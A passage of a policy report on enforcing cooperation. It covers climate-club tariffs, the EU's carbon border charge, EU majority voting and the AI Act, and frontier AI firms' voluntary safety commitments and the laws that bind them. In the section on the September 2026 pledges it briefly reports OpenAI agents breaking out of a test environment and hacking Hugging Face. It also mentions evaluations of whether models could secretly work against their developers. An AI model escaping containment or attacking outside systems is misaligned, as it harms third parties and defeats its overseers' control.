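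Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested the idea in a model with 15 world regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. With no tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them. The cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price, while a given tariff does the same damage at any carbon price. If each further cut costs steadily more than the last, doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples the total cost of joining.

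Nordhaus's tariffs can also benefit the members, because a large importer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. This makes the threat credible in his model, provided outsiders don't retaliate. *Boon or Bane?* notes that most studies favourable to tariffs assume no retaliation. Altiorem's *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions*, a summary of closely related research, reports that when outsiders can retaliate, sanctions still help large coalitions grow but may break up small ones. This matches the numerical example above, in which a club of four could not afford to impose penalties.

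Other economists question the threat more generally. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated an embargo and found that it could stabilise an agreement, but could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much countries differ. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements on parts of the problem, such as individual gases. Trade restrictions were easier to use for ozone because CFCs were a small part of any economy, whereas almost everything a country exports involves greenhouse gases.

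### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union has introduced something similar to Nordhaus's club on a smaller scale, though no government has set up the club itself. The EU's carbon border charge applies to imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge tracks the price of the EU's own emission permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Countries are exempt if they belong to the EU's carbon market, as Norway does, or have linked their own to it, as Switzerland has.

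The charge is a much weaker threat than a tariff on all trade. A steelmaker can send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting its total emissions. The charge also starts low, because EU producers still receive many of their permits free, and importers get a matching reduction that will end only in 2034. It applies to goods imported since January 2026, but the EU planned to wait until February 2027 to start selling the certificates that importers need. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore shows how governments reacted to the charge before importers had paid it.

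Some governments reacted as the theory predicts. Turkey, which exports a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Britain agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking its market with the EU's, which would exempt British exports from the charge. The charge probably encouraged these decisions, but China had long planned a wider market and Britain had priced carbon for years. A country can also set a carbon price far below the EU's, but its exporters then still owe most of the charge.

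Other governments resisted. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025. That August the EU promised the United States that it would work on additional flexibility in applying the charge. India says that its trade deal with the EU, concluded in January 2026, entitles it to any flexibility the EU grants another country. A concession to one powerful holdout could therefore spread to others. So far the charge has encouraged some carbon pricing but has not produced a group of states that accept a common level of effort.

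### What an AI club could withhold

Members of a club on frontier AI could threaten to withhold four main things from outsiders.

| Withheld | Why it would hurt | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few countries, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, control essential steps in production | Chips already delivered keep working, smugglers can supply more, and the target can build its own industry |
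| Cloud computing | Providers can cut off a customer almost at once | It matters little to a state with enough data centres of its own |
| AI models | Developers can close accounts | Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public, and outsiders may have good substitutes |
| Markets | Developers need customers to pay for training | Members lose products that their own firms and public services use |

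Chips are the closest parallel to CFCs, because so few suppliers can make them. But while the ozone treaty's ban on imports from outsiders protected members' chemical firms from competitors that faced no limits, a ban on chip exports costs members' firms sales, which gives them reason to lobby against it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

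A ban on outsiders' AI products would be easier to sustain in countries with strong AI developers, since those developers would gain customers. It would be harder in the many countries that depend on foreign models.

Retaliation is also a serious risk. In October 2025, after the United States widened its export controls, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. A club of a few middle powers would be more exposed to such pressure than the United States was.

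The penalty an AI club would need depends on how much a country gives up by joining. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting a cap on AI training, so the prospect of losing its chip supply could easily be enough. Its membership would still be useful, because developers could not move there to escape the cap. The United States and China would give up much more, because each considers AI central to its security, and other states probably have nothing to withhold that would outweigh that loss. The United States also controls much of what a club could withhold, so a club without it would have to rely on access to its members' markets and on a few essential goods such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

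The threat to withhold chips may also weaken with use. Each year without imports gives the excluded state more reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the club loses its leverage. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by offering newcomers money and substitutes, and by letting non-parties that met the limits keep trading. An AI club could likewise sell chips to any state that kept to the cap and admitted inspectors, whether or not it had signed.

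## Majority voting in the European Union and the AI Act

The 27 members of the European Union accept majority votes on most of their common laws, while the parties to the ozone treaty accept them on a short list of chemicals. Ministers from the member governments vote in the Council of the EU, which shares lawmaking power with the elected European Parliament. In 2024 the two adopted the AI Act, which puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy had opposed those duties, but none of them had a veto.

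### From national vetoes to majority votes

The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, provided for majority votes on farm prices and several other subjects from January 1966. French President Charles de Gaulle objected, and his ministers stayed away from the Council from July 1965. They returned after the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, in which the six members agreed that when a decision touched a country's "very important interests", they would try to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that talks in such cases must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the members recorded their disagreement.

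The compromise didn't change the treaty, so majority votes remained legal. For most of the next two decades, governments seldom held them because each expected to need the same protection one day. But in May 1982, when Britain tried to block a decision on farm prices to get a smaller budget contribution, the other governments outvoted it because farm prices were not its real concern.

The Single European Act, in force from July 1987, allowed majority votes on most of the laws needed for a single market. It kept unanimity for taxation, the free movement of people and workers' rights. Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed writing a new treaty but ratified this one, partly because British firms wanted to sell in markets that other governments' vetoes kept closed. A government is more willing to give up its veto when it expects to gain from others losing theirs. The Single European Act's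 provision on the single market survives as Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is the main legal basis of the AI Act.

Changing the voting rules required every member's consent, so a state that stood to lose could demand concessions in return. Poland lost voting weight under the Lisbon Treaty, which introduced the current majority voting test. The EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina says the test applied only from November 2014, five years after the treaty entered into force, because Poland had asked for a delay. According to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, Polish lobbying in 2007 also won large minorities the right to demand further talks before a vote takes effect.

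### One state short of a block

The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* describes the voting rule used for about 80% of EU legislation. A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, passes if at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. An abstention counts as a vote against. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so if only three oppose a law, it passes however many people they represent.

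That last condition became important in November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes how France, Germany and Italy reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies and opposed binding rules on foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different products. France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

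The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the shares of the EU population used for voting in 2023. Germany had 18.59%, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%. The table uses these figures, though a vote in 2024 would have used slightly different ones.

| States voting against | Share of population | Result if all others vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 47.07% | Law passes, because only three states oppose it |
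| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Law fails |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.69% | Law passes, because the opponents have less than 35% |
| France | 15.16% | Law passes |

The three states were well above the required 35% of the EU population, but a formal block also needed a fourth state, which could be any other member and could simply abstain. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) expected no qualified majority for statutory rules on these models without the three. The voting rule did not guarantee that outcome, but the forecast was reasonable because only one of the other 24 governments had to withhold its support.

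Germany's position was decisive. In early 2024 Austria also had reservations and Slovakia wanted clarifications, but with Germany in favour, France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia together could not have blocked the law. Austria worried that it protected people's data too weakly, while France thought it too strict on developers, so even if they had had the votes to defeat the text, they would have struggled to agree on a replacement.

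### What the three governments obtained

Italy, France and Germany set out their demands in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The table compares their position with the one Parliament had adopted that June and with the final law.

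| | Parliament, June 2023 | The three states, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest duties | All foundation models | None, and no separate tier for powerful models | Models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Main duties | Reduce risks, test, document and register the model | Publish a model card describing its abilities, limits and tests | Documentation for most models, plus testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the top tier |
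| Role of codes | Supplementary | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first, possible later for repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments lost on their main demands. They had opposed two tiers and sanctions from the outset, and the law contains both. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, a year after the duties began. This delay gave developers something like the observation period the three governments wanted, but it was shorter and had a fixed end.

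France, Germany and Italy did better compared with Parliament's draft, because smaller models were exempt from the strictest duties and openly released models below the top tier were exempt from most of the documentation requirements. But it is hard to credit the three countries with this, because negotiators had already been discussing a tiered approach and, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, their paper made such a compromise less likely.

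Parliament also had to consent, and it insisted on binding rules. A blocking minority in the Council could therefore have stopped the law but could not have written codes of conduct into it. After the two sides reached a deal in December 2023, France looked for allies to reopen or reject it. Bertuzzi (2024) reports that Belgium, which chaired the Council from January, told members they could accept the text as it stood or reject it. Germany's digital minister was isolated within his own coalition and dropped his objections. Italy chose to avoid a quarrel while it chaired the G7. The French government was divided, because its interior ministry liked the law's exceptions for police and its culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders.

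France then settled for small changes. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble. French officials said they had been heard, though they had an interest in presenting the outcome that way.

The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Ministers did the same on 21 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). Not every government was necessarily content. Once Germany had changed sides, a French vote against the law would have achieved nothing, while a vote in favour kept some goodwill for the next stage. If the Council had needed unanimity, France could have held out alone that January, and the other states might well have had to give up the duties on powerful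 models to win its consent. Leicht is right that the AI Act came close to failing once leaders saw it as economic strategy, but majority voting seems to have helped save it.

### The postponement of 2026

Bertuzzi noted in 2024 that the Commission still had to issue around 20 pieces of secondary legislation, which gave governments further chances to influence the AI Act. They also amended the Act itself before much of it applied.

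The amendment concerned "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess borrowers. Their developers' duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In November, a day before the Commission proposed the amendment, France and Germany backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the proposal as part of a wider simplification programme that EU leaders had requested.

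There was also a practical reason for delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. But a round of talks in April 2026 failed. The Jakarta Post's *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak complaining that companies that "did their homework" now faced chaos. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force in late July, less than a week before the original deadline.

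The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The same law gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers, including on-site inspections. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, an addition that followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok.

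Companies and governments that wanted looser rules thus obtained more by asking for a delay than France had by threatening to block the law. However, the duties on general-purpose models, which had begun on schedule in August 2025, stayed in force. The episode also illustrates a drawback of majority rule for anyone who wants durable limits on AI, since a majority can loosen a limit as easily as it adopted it. If amending the AI Act had required unanimity, a single government that favoured the original timetable could have kept it.

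### Where one state can still refuse

Taxation and most foreign policy decisions still need unanimity. In 2022 Hungary used its veto to block both an EU-wide minimum tax on large companies and an €18 billion loan to Ukraine. At the time, the other governments were deciding whether to freeze €7.5 billion of Hungary's EU funding over corruption, and they could outvote Hungary on that decision. In December Hungary lifted both vetoes. The governments froze €6.3 billion instead of the full €7.5 billion that the Commission had recommended. They also approved a recovery plan that could bring Hungary €5.8 billion in grants if it carried out reforms.

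Officials justified the smaller freeze by citing reforms Hungary had already made, and no published agreement tied the reduction to the vetoes. Still, the timing strongly suggests a trade. If so, Hungary's vetoes on tax and aid gave it bargaining power over a decision it could not veto.

In September 2026 eleven members, led by Germany, asked the EU to rein in foreign policy vetoes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength". They want governments to abstain instead of blocking, and to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. They also want to explore using a treaty clause that permits a switch to majority votes, but activating it requires unanimity. Mediafax's *Adio, Veto!* notes that small members value the veto as a last resort and that none of the Baltic states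 signed.

### Enhanced cooperation

When some members refuse a proposal, the others can sometimes adopt it for themselves through enhanced cooperation. At least nine states must take part, and the Council must first find that the EU as a whole cannot reach agreement within a reasonable time. It then authorises the group by qualified majority, with Parliament's consent, except in foreign policy, where authorisation needs unanimity. All members may join the discussions, but only participants vote. The qualified majority is calculated from the participants alone (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). The resulting law binds only the participants, though others can join later if they meet the conditions.

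In 2011, 25 of the EU's 27 member states at the time went ahead with a patent valid across much of the EU without Spain and Italy, which held out because the plan favoured English, French and German. Both challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost. Italy joined in 2015, and the patent became available in 2023.

Eleven states obtained authorisation in 2013 for a tax on financial transactions but never adopted it. Because it was a tax, all the participants still had to agree, and they worried that trading would move to countries outside the group.

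Enhanced cooperation also leaves a holdout with power if the participating countries need something that belongs to all members. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed that 24 countries would lend Ukraine €90 billion through enhanced cooperation, with Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic bearing none of the cost. But guaranteeing the loan with the EU's budget required a change in budget rules that all 27 had to approve. Early in 2026, according to Mediafax, Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán blocked the loan over a dispute with Ukraine about an oil pipeline. Hungary was already exempt from the costs, but it used the need for its approval of the rule change to make a separate demand.

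A few EU members could in principle use the procedure for stricter AI rules, but the treaties forbid such a group to undermine the single market or distort competition. A limit on which models companies may sell would be hard to reconcile with those conditions. A limit on training would disrupt trade less, but developers could move the work to a neighbouring member state.

### Why outvoted governments comply

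EU members obey most laws they voted against, partly because of the courts. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without a vote in the national parliament, and national courts must follow it even where it conflicts with national law. For general-purpose models, the Commission supervises and fines companies directly, so the French government could not have protected Mistral by neglecting to enforce the rules.

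The Court of Justice can also fine governments. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. The Commission can make such deductions because most members receive money from a common budget.

A member state can permanently escape majority votes only by leaving the EU, and it would then lose its place in the single market unless it negotiated new terms of access. Members also deal with each other on hundreds of other laws, so a government that ignores a vote it lost can expect less help when it needs a majority itself.

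These pressures don't always work. In September 2015 the Council outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on a plan to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece. Hungary accepted none and the Czech Republic very few. Poland, which had voted for the plan, changed its position after an election. The Court ruled against all three countries in 2020, more than two years after the plan expired. Governments that regard a limit on AI as a threat to their security might resist as stubbornly. The AI Act avoids this problem by excluding systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

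Most international bodies have much weaker means of enforcing a vote than the EU. The UN's International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the UN has no single market to exclude a state from. The WTO has a court-like system and trade penalties, but it appoints its appeal judges by consensus. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, and the appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses at the first stage can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

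## AI firms that refuse voluntary safety commitments, and laws that bind them

The EU's AI Act binds any developer that sells in Europe, whether or not the developer agrees to it. Most other limits on frontier AI companies began as voluntary promises. Few companies have refused outright to make them, but more have signed and then done only part of what they promised.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

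In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model parameters from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI never did.

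The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Apple 13%. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models' parameters. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both groups had had more than 15 months to carry out the commitments.

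These scores measure what companies disclose, and a company may do more than it publishes, especially on security. Some high marks mean little, because companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the tests on labelling such content. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. A company has little reason to refuse to promise that it will work on "protecting children", so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that companies accept limits.

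Sixteen companies made more specific commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promises but said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

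Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. Of these twenty, twelve had published a safety framework by December 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

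### The European code that Meta refused

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first list of roughly two dozen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

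Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back frontier model development in Europe. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis. For example, the code generally expects outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, which the Act does not spell out. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

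Neither company could delay the code or weaken it for the others by refusing. Meta gained some freedom in how to comply, but it still had to show compliance by other means. The European Commission also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

### How one laggard weakens the rest

Safety testing takes time, staff and computing power, so a company that skips it can release models sooner and more cheaply. Its rivals may then cut their own precautions to keep up. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

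Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its 2023 pledge to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it would delay development only if it both had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe serious. It promised regular risk reports and published safety goals instead, and it listed measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not necessarily adopt alone.

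Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the policy, told Time that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a clear tripwire, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

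Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals were only months behind. But a pledge to pause matters most in that situation, since a company far ahead loses little by stopping. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, which had no exception for competition.

Such conditions give every leading developer something like a veto. If each of five companies will hold back only when the other four do, all five will stop holding back once any one of them does. Rivals could meet a treaty's condition by ratifying it, but there is no agreement that Anthropic's rivals could join to restore its pledge.

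### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

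Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back alone when it sees a danger, but its rivals then have to trust its judgment and cannot count on it to do the same next time.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from more than 100 researchers and others, sets out what credible evaluation would need. Evaluators would have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and would accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter cites supportive posts by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but none from Meta.

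By December Anthropic had come closer to its pledge than OpenAI had.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six METR staff have offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Each evaluator has access for an agreed set of questions |
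| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval unless OpenAI is told |
| Publication | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings | Apollo may publish, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff tell it |

Under Anthropic's arrangement, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR may publicly dispute a redaction, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish all the relevant information itself because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Accenture fits the letter's conditions less well. It also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and according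 to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's team will stay for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

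Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. The evaluators will study serious questions, such as whether a model could work against its developers without their noticing. But OpenAI had promised "employee-like access" without defining it, so it could decide how much of that pledge to deliver.

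The White House obtained a wider but vaguer commitment on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor
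- an independent committee of the board

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

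The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord's main advance on the European code is that Meta signed it, perhaps because it lets the companies write the standards themselves.

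AI firms that write voluntary safety commitments together take a legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. A law that required the same restraint would largely remove that risk.

### Why a heavier fine can backfire

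A company decides whether to join a safety scheme and then whether to comply, as states do in Verdier's model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors may also punish a company that has done nothing wrong, a possibility that Verdier's model leaves out.

Let *V* be what a company gains from joining, such as customers' trust, and *C* the cost of complying. A cheat avoids *C* and makes an extra profit *G*. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the chance that a cheat has to pay it and *e* the chance that an honest company has to pay it by mistake. A company that stays out gets zero, one that joins and complies expects *V* − *C* − *eF*, and one that joins and cheats expects *V* + *G* − *pF*. Complying is better than cheating if

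(*p* − *e*)*F* > *C* + *G*,

and joining honestly is better than staying out if

*V* − *C* > *eF*.

Suppose *V* is $50 million, *C* is $20 million and *G* is $10 million, and one honest company in twenty is fined by mistake.

| Fine | Chance of catching a cheat | Gain from complying | Gain from cheating | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 35 | Joins and cheats |
| 300 | 25% | 15 | −15 | Joins and complies |
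| 700 | 25% | −5 | −115 | Stays out |
| 100 | 50% | 25 | 10 | Joins and complies |

Tripling the fine stops the cheating but costs each honest member 10 in expected fines, and a fine of 700 drives honest companies away. Doubling the chance of detection stops the cheating at the original fine and costs honest companies nothing, provided that better detection doesn't produce more false accusations or expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned that evaluators might leak such secrets, which is a reason to expect some harm to honest companies in practice.

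Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty fits the model, because a company that cannot tell what a rule requires is more likely to break it by accident. Clearer rules would attract reluctant companies without reducing the penalties for cheating.

A law changes the model by making it expensive to stay out. If a company would lose a market worth 200 by refusing the rules, it would comply and accept the risk of a fine of 700, since its expected loss from the fine is only 5. A holdout can then only obey the law, break it or leave the market.

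### Turning common practice into law

Legislators can avoid much of the usual resistance by requiring what leading companies already do. Such a law changes little for those companies and assures them that rivals cannot gain an advantage by doing less. Anthropic gave this reason for endorsing California's SB 53, arguing that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

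| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
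| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, on much the same definition | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a new state office to oversee developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with the heaviest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

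Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for safety audits. California also created a process for validating AI auditors in autumn 2026.

Most leading developers had already published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and they routinely publish test results with new models. SB 53 therefore requires little change from them, but it makes it illegal to stop publishing or to mislead the public about the risks. Its duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers depart more from earlier practice. So do the audits Illinois requires, though the companies that signed the White House accord have since promised to hire auditors.

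These laws mostly let each company set its own level of safety. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge.

The American penalties are also small for companies of this size. If the authorities catch a quarter of violations, a fine of $1 million deters only violations worth less than $250,000 to the company. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which at the same detection rate would deter violations worth up to €150 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the deterrent in both cases.

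General laws can also apply to voluntary promises. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

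If Bonta wins, companies will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones. SB 53 limits the second effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though a company can still word it cautiously.

### Does the strategy lock in a low standard?

A law built on common practice may set the standard at whatever reluctant companies will tolerate. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to undergo yearly audits. The less strict SB 53 passed a year later, after its sponsor had limited it mainly to disclosure. New York's legislature had approved penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but after SB 53 passed, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to a tenth of those amounts and brought much of the text into line with California's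 law.

Illinois is the best counterevidence, because within a year it extended the shared standard beyond disclosure by adding audits. A legal minimum also doesn't stop companies from doing more, but it cannot bring about a safeguard that no leading company wants, such as a cap on training.

Opponents also say that safety rules protect incumbents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

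The thresholds address much of this concern, because few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue could train a very powerful model and still escape California's heaviest duties. Such laws do cost laggards more than leaders, but the added cost stops laggards from undercutting the other firms.

Foreign and open-weight developers are harder to regulate. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Its training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold and also below the EU's. Fines are little threat to a developer with no assets or customers in the jurisdiction that imposes them, even if people there download its models. American state laws still cover most of the leading developers. But those developers cannot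 rely on these laws to hold foreign rivals to the same limits, which would take an agreement between governments.

### Federal pre-emption

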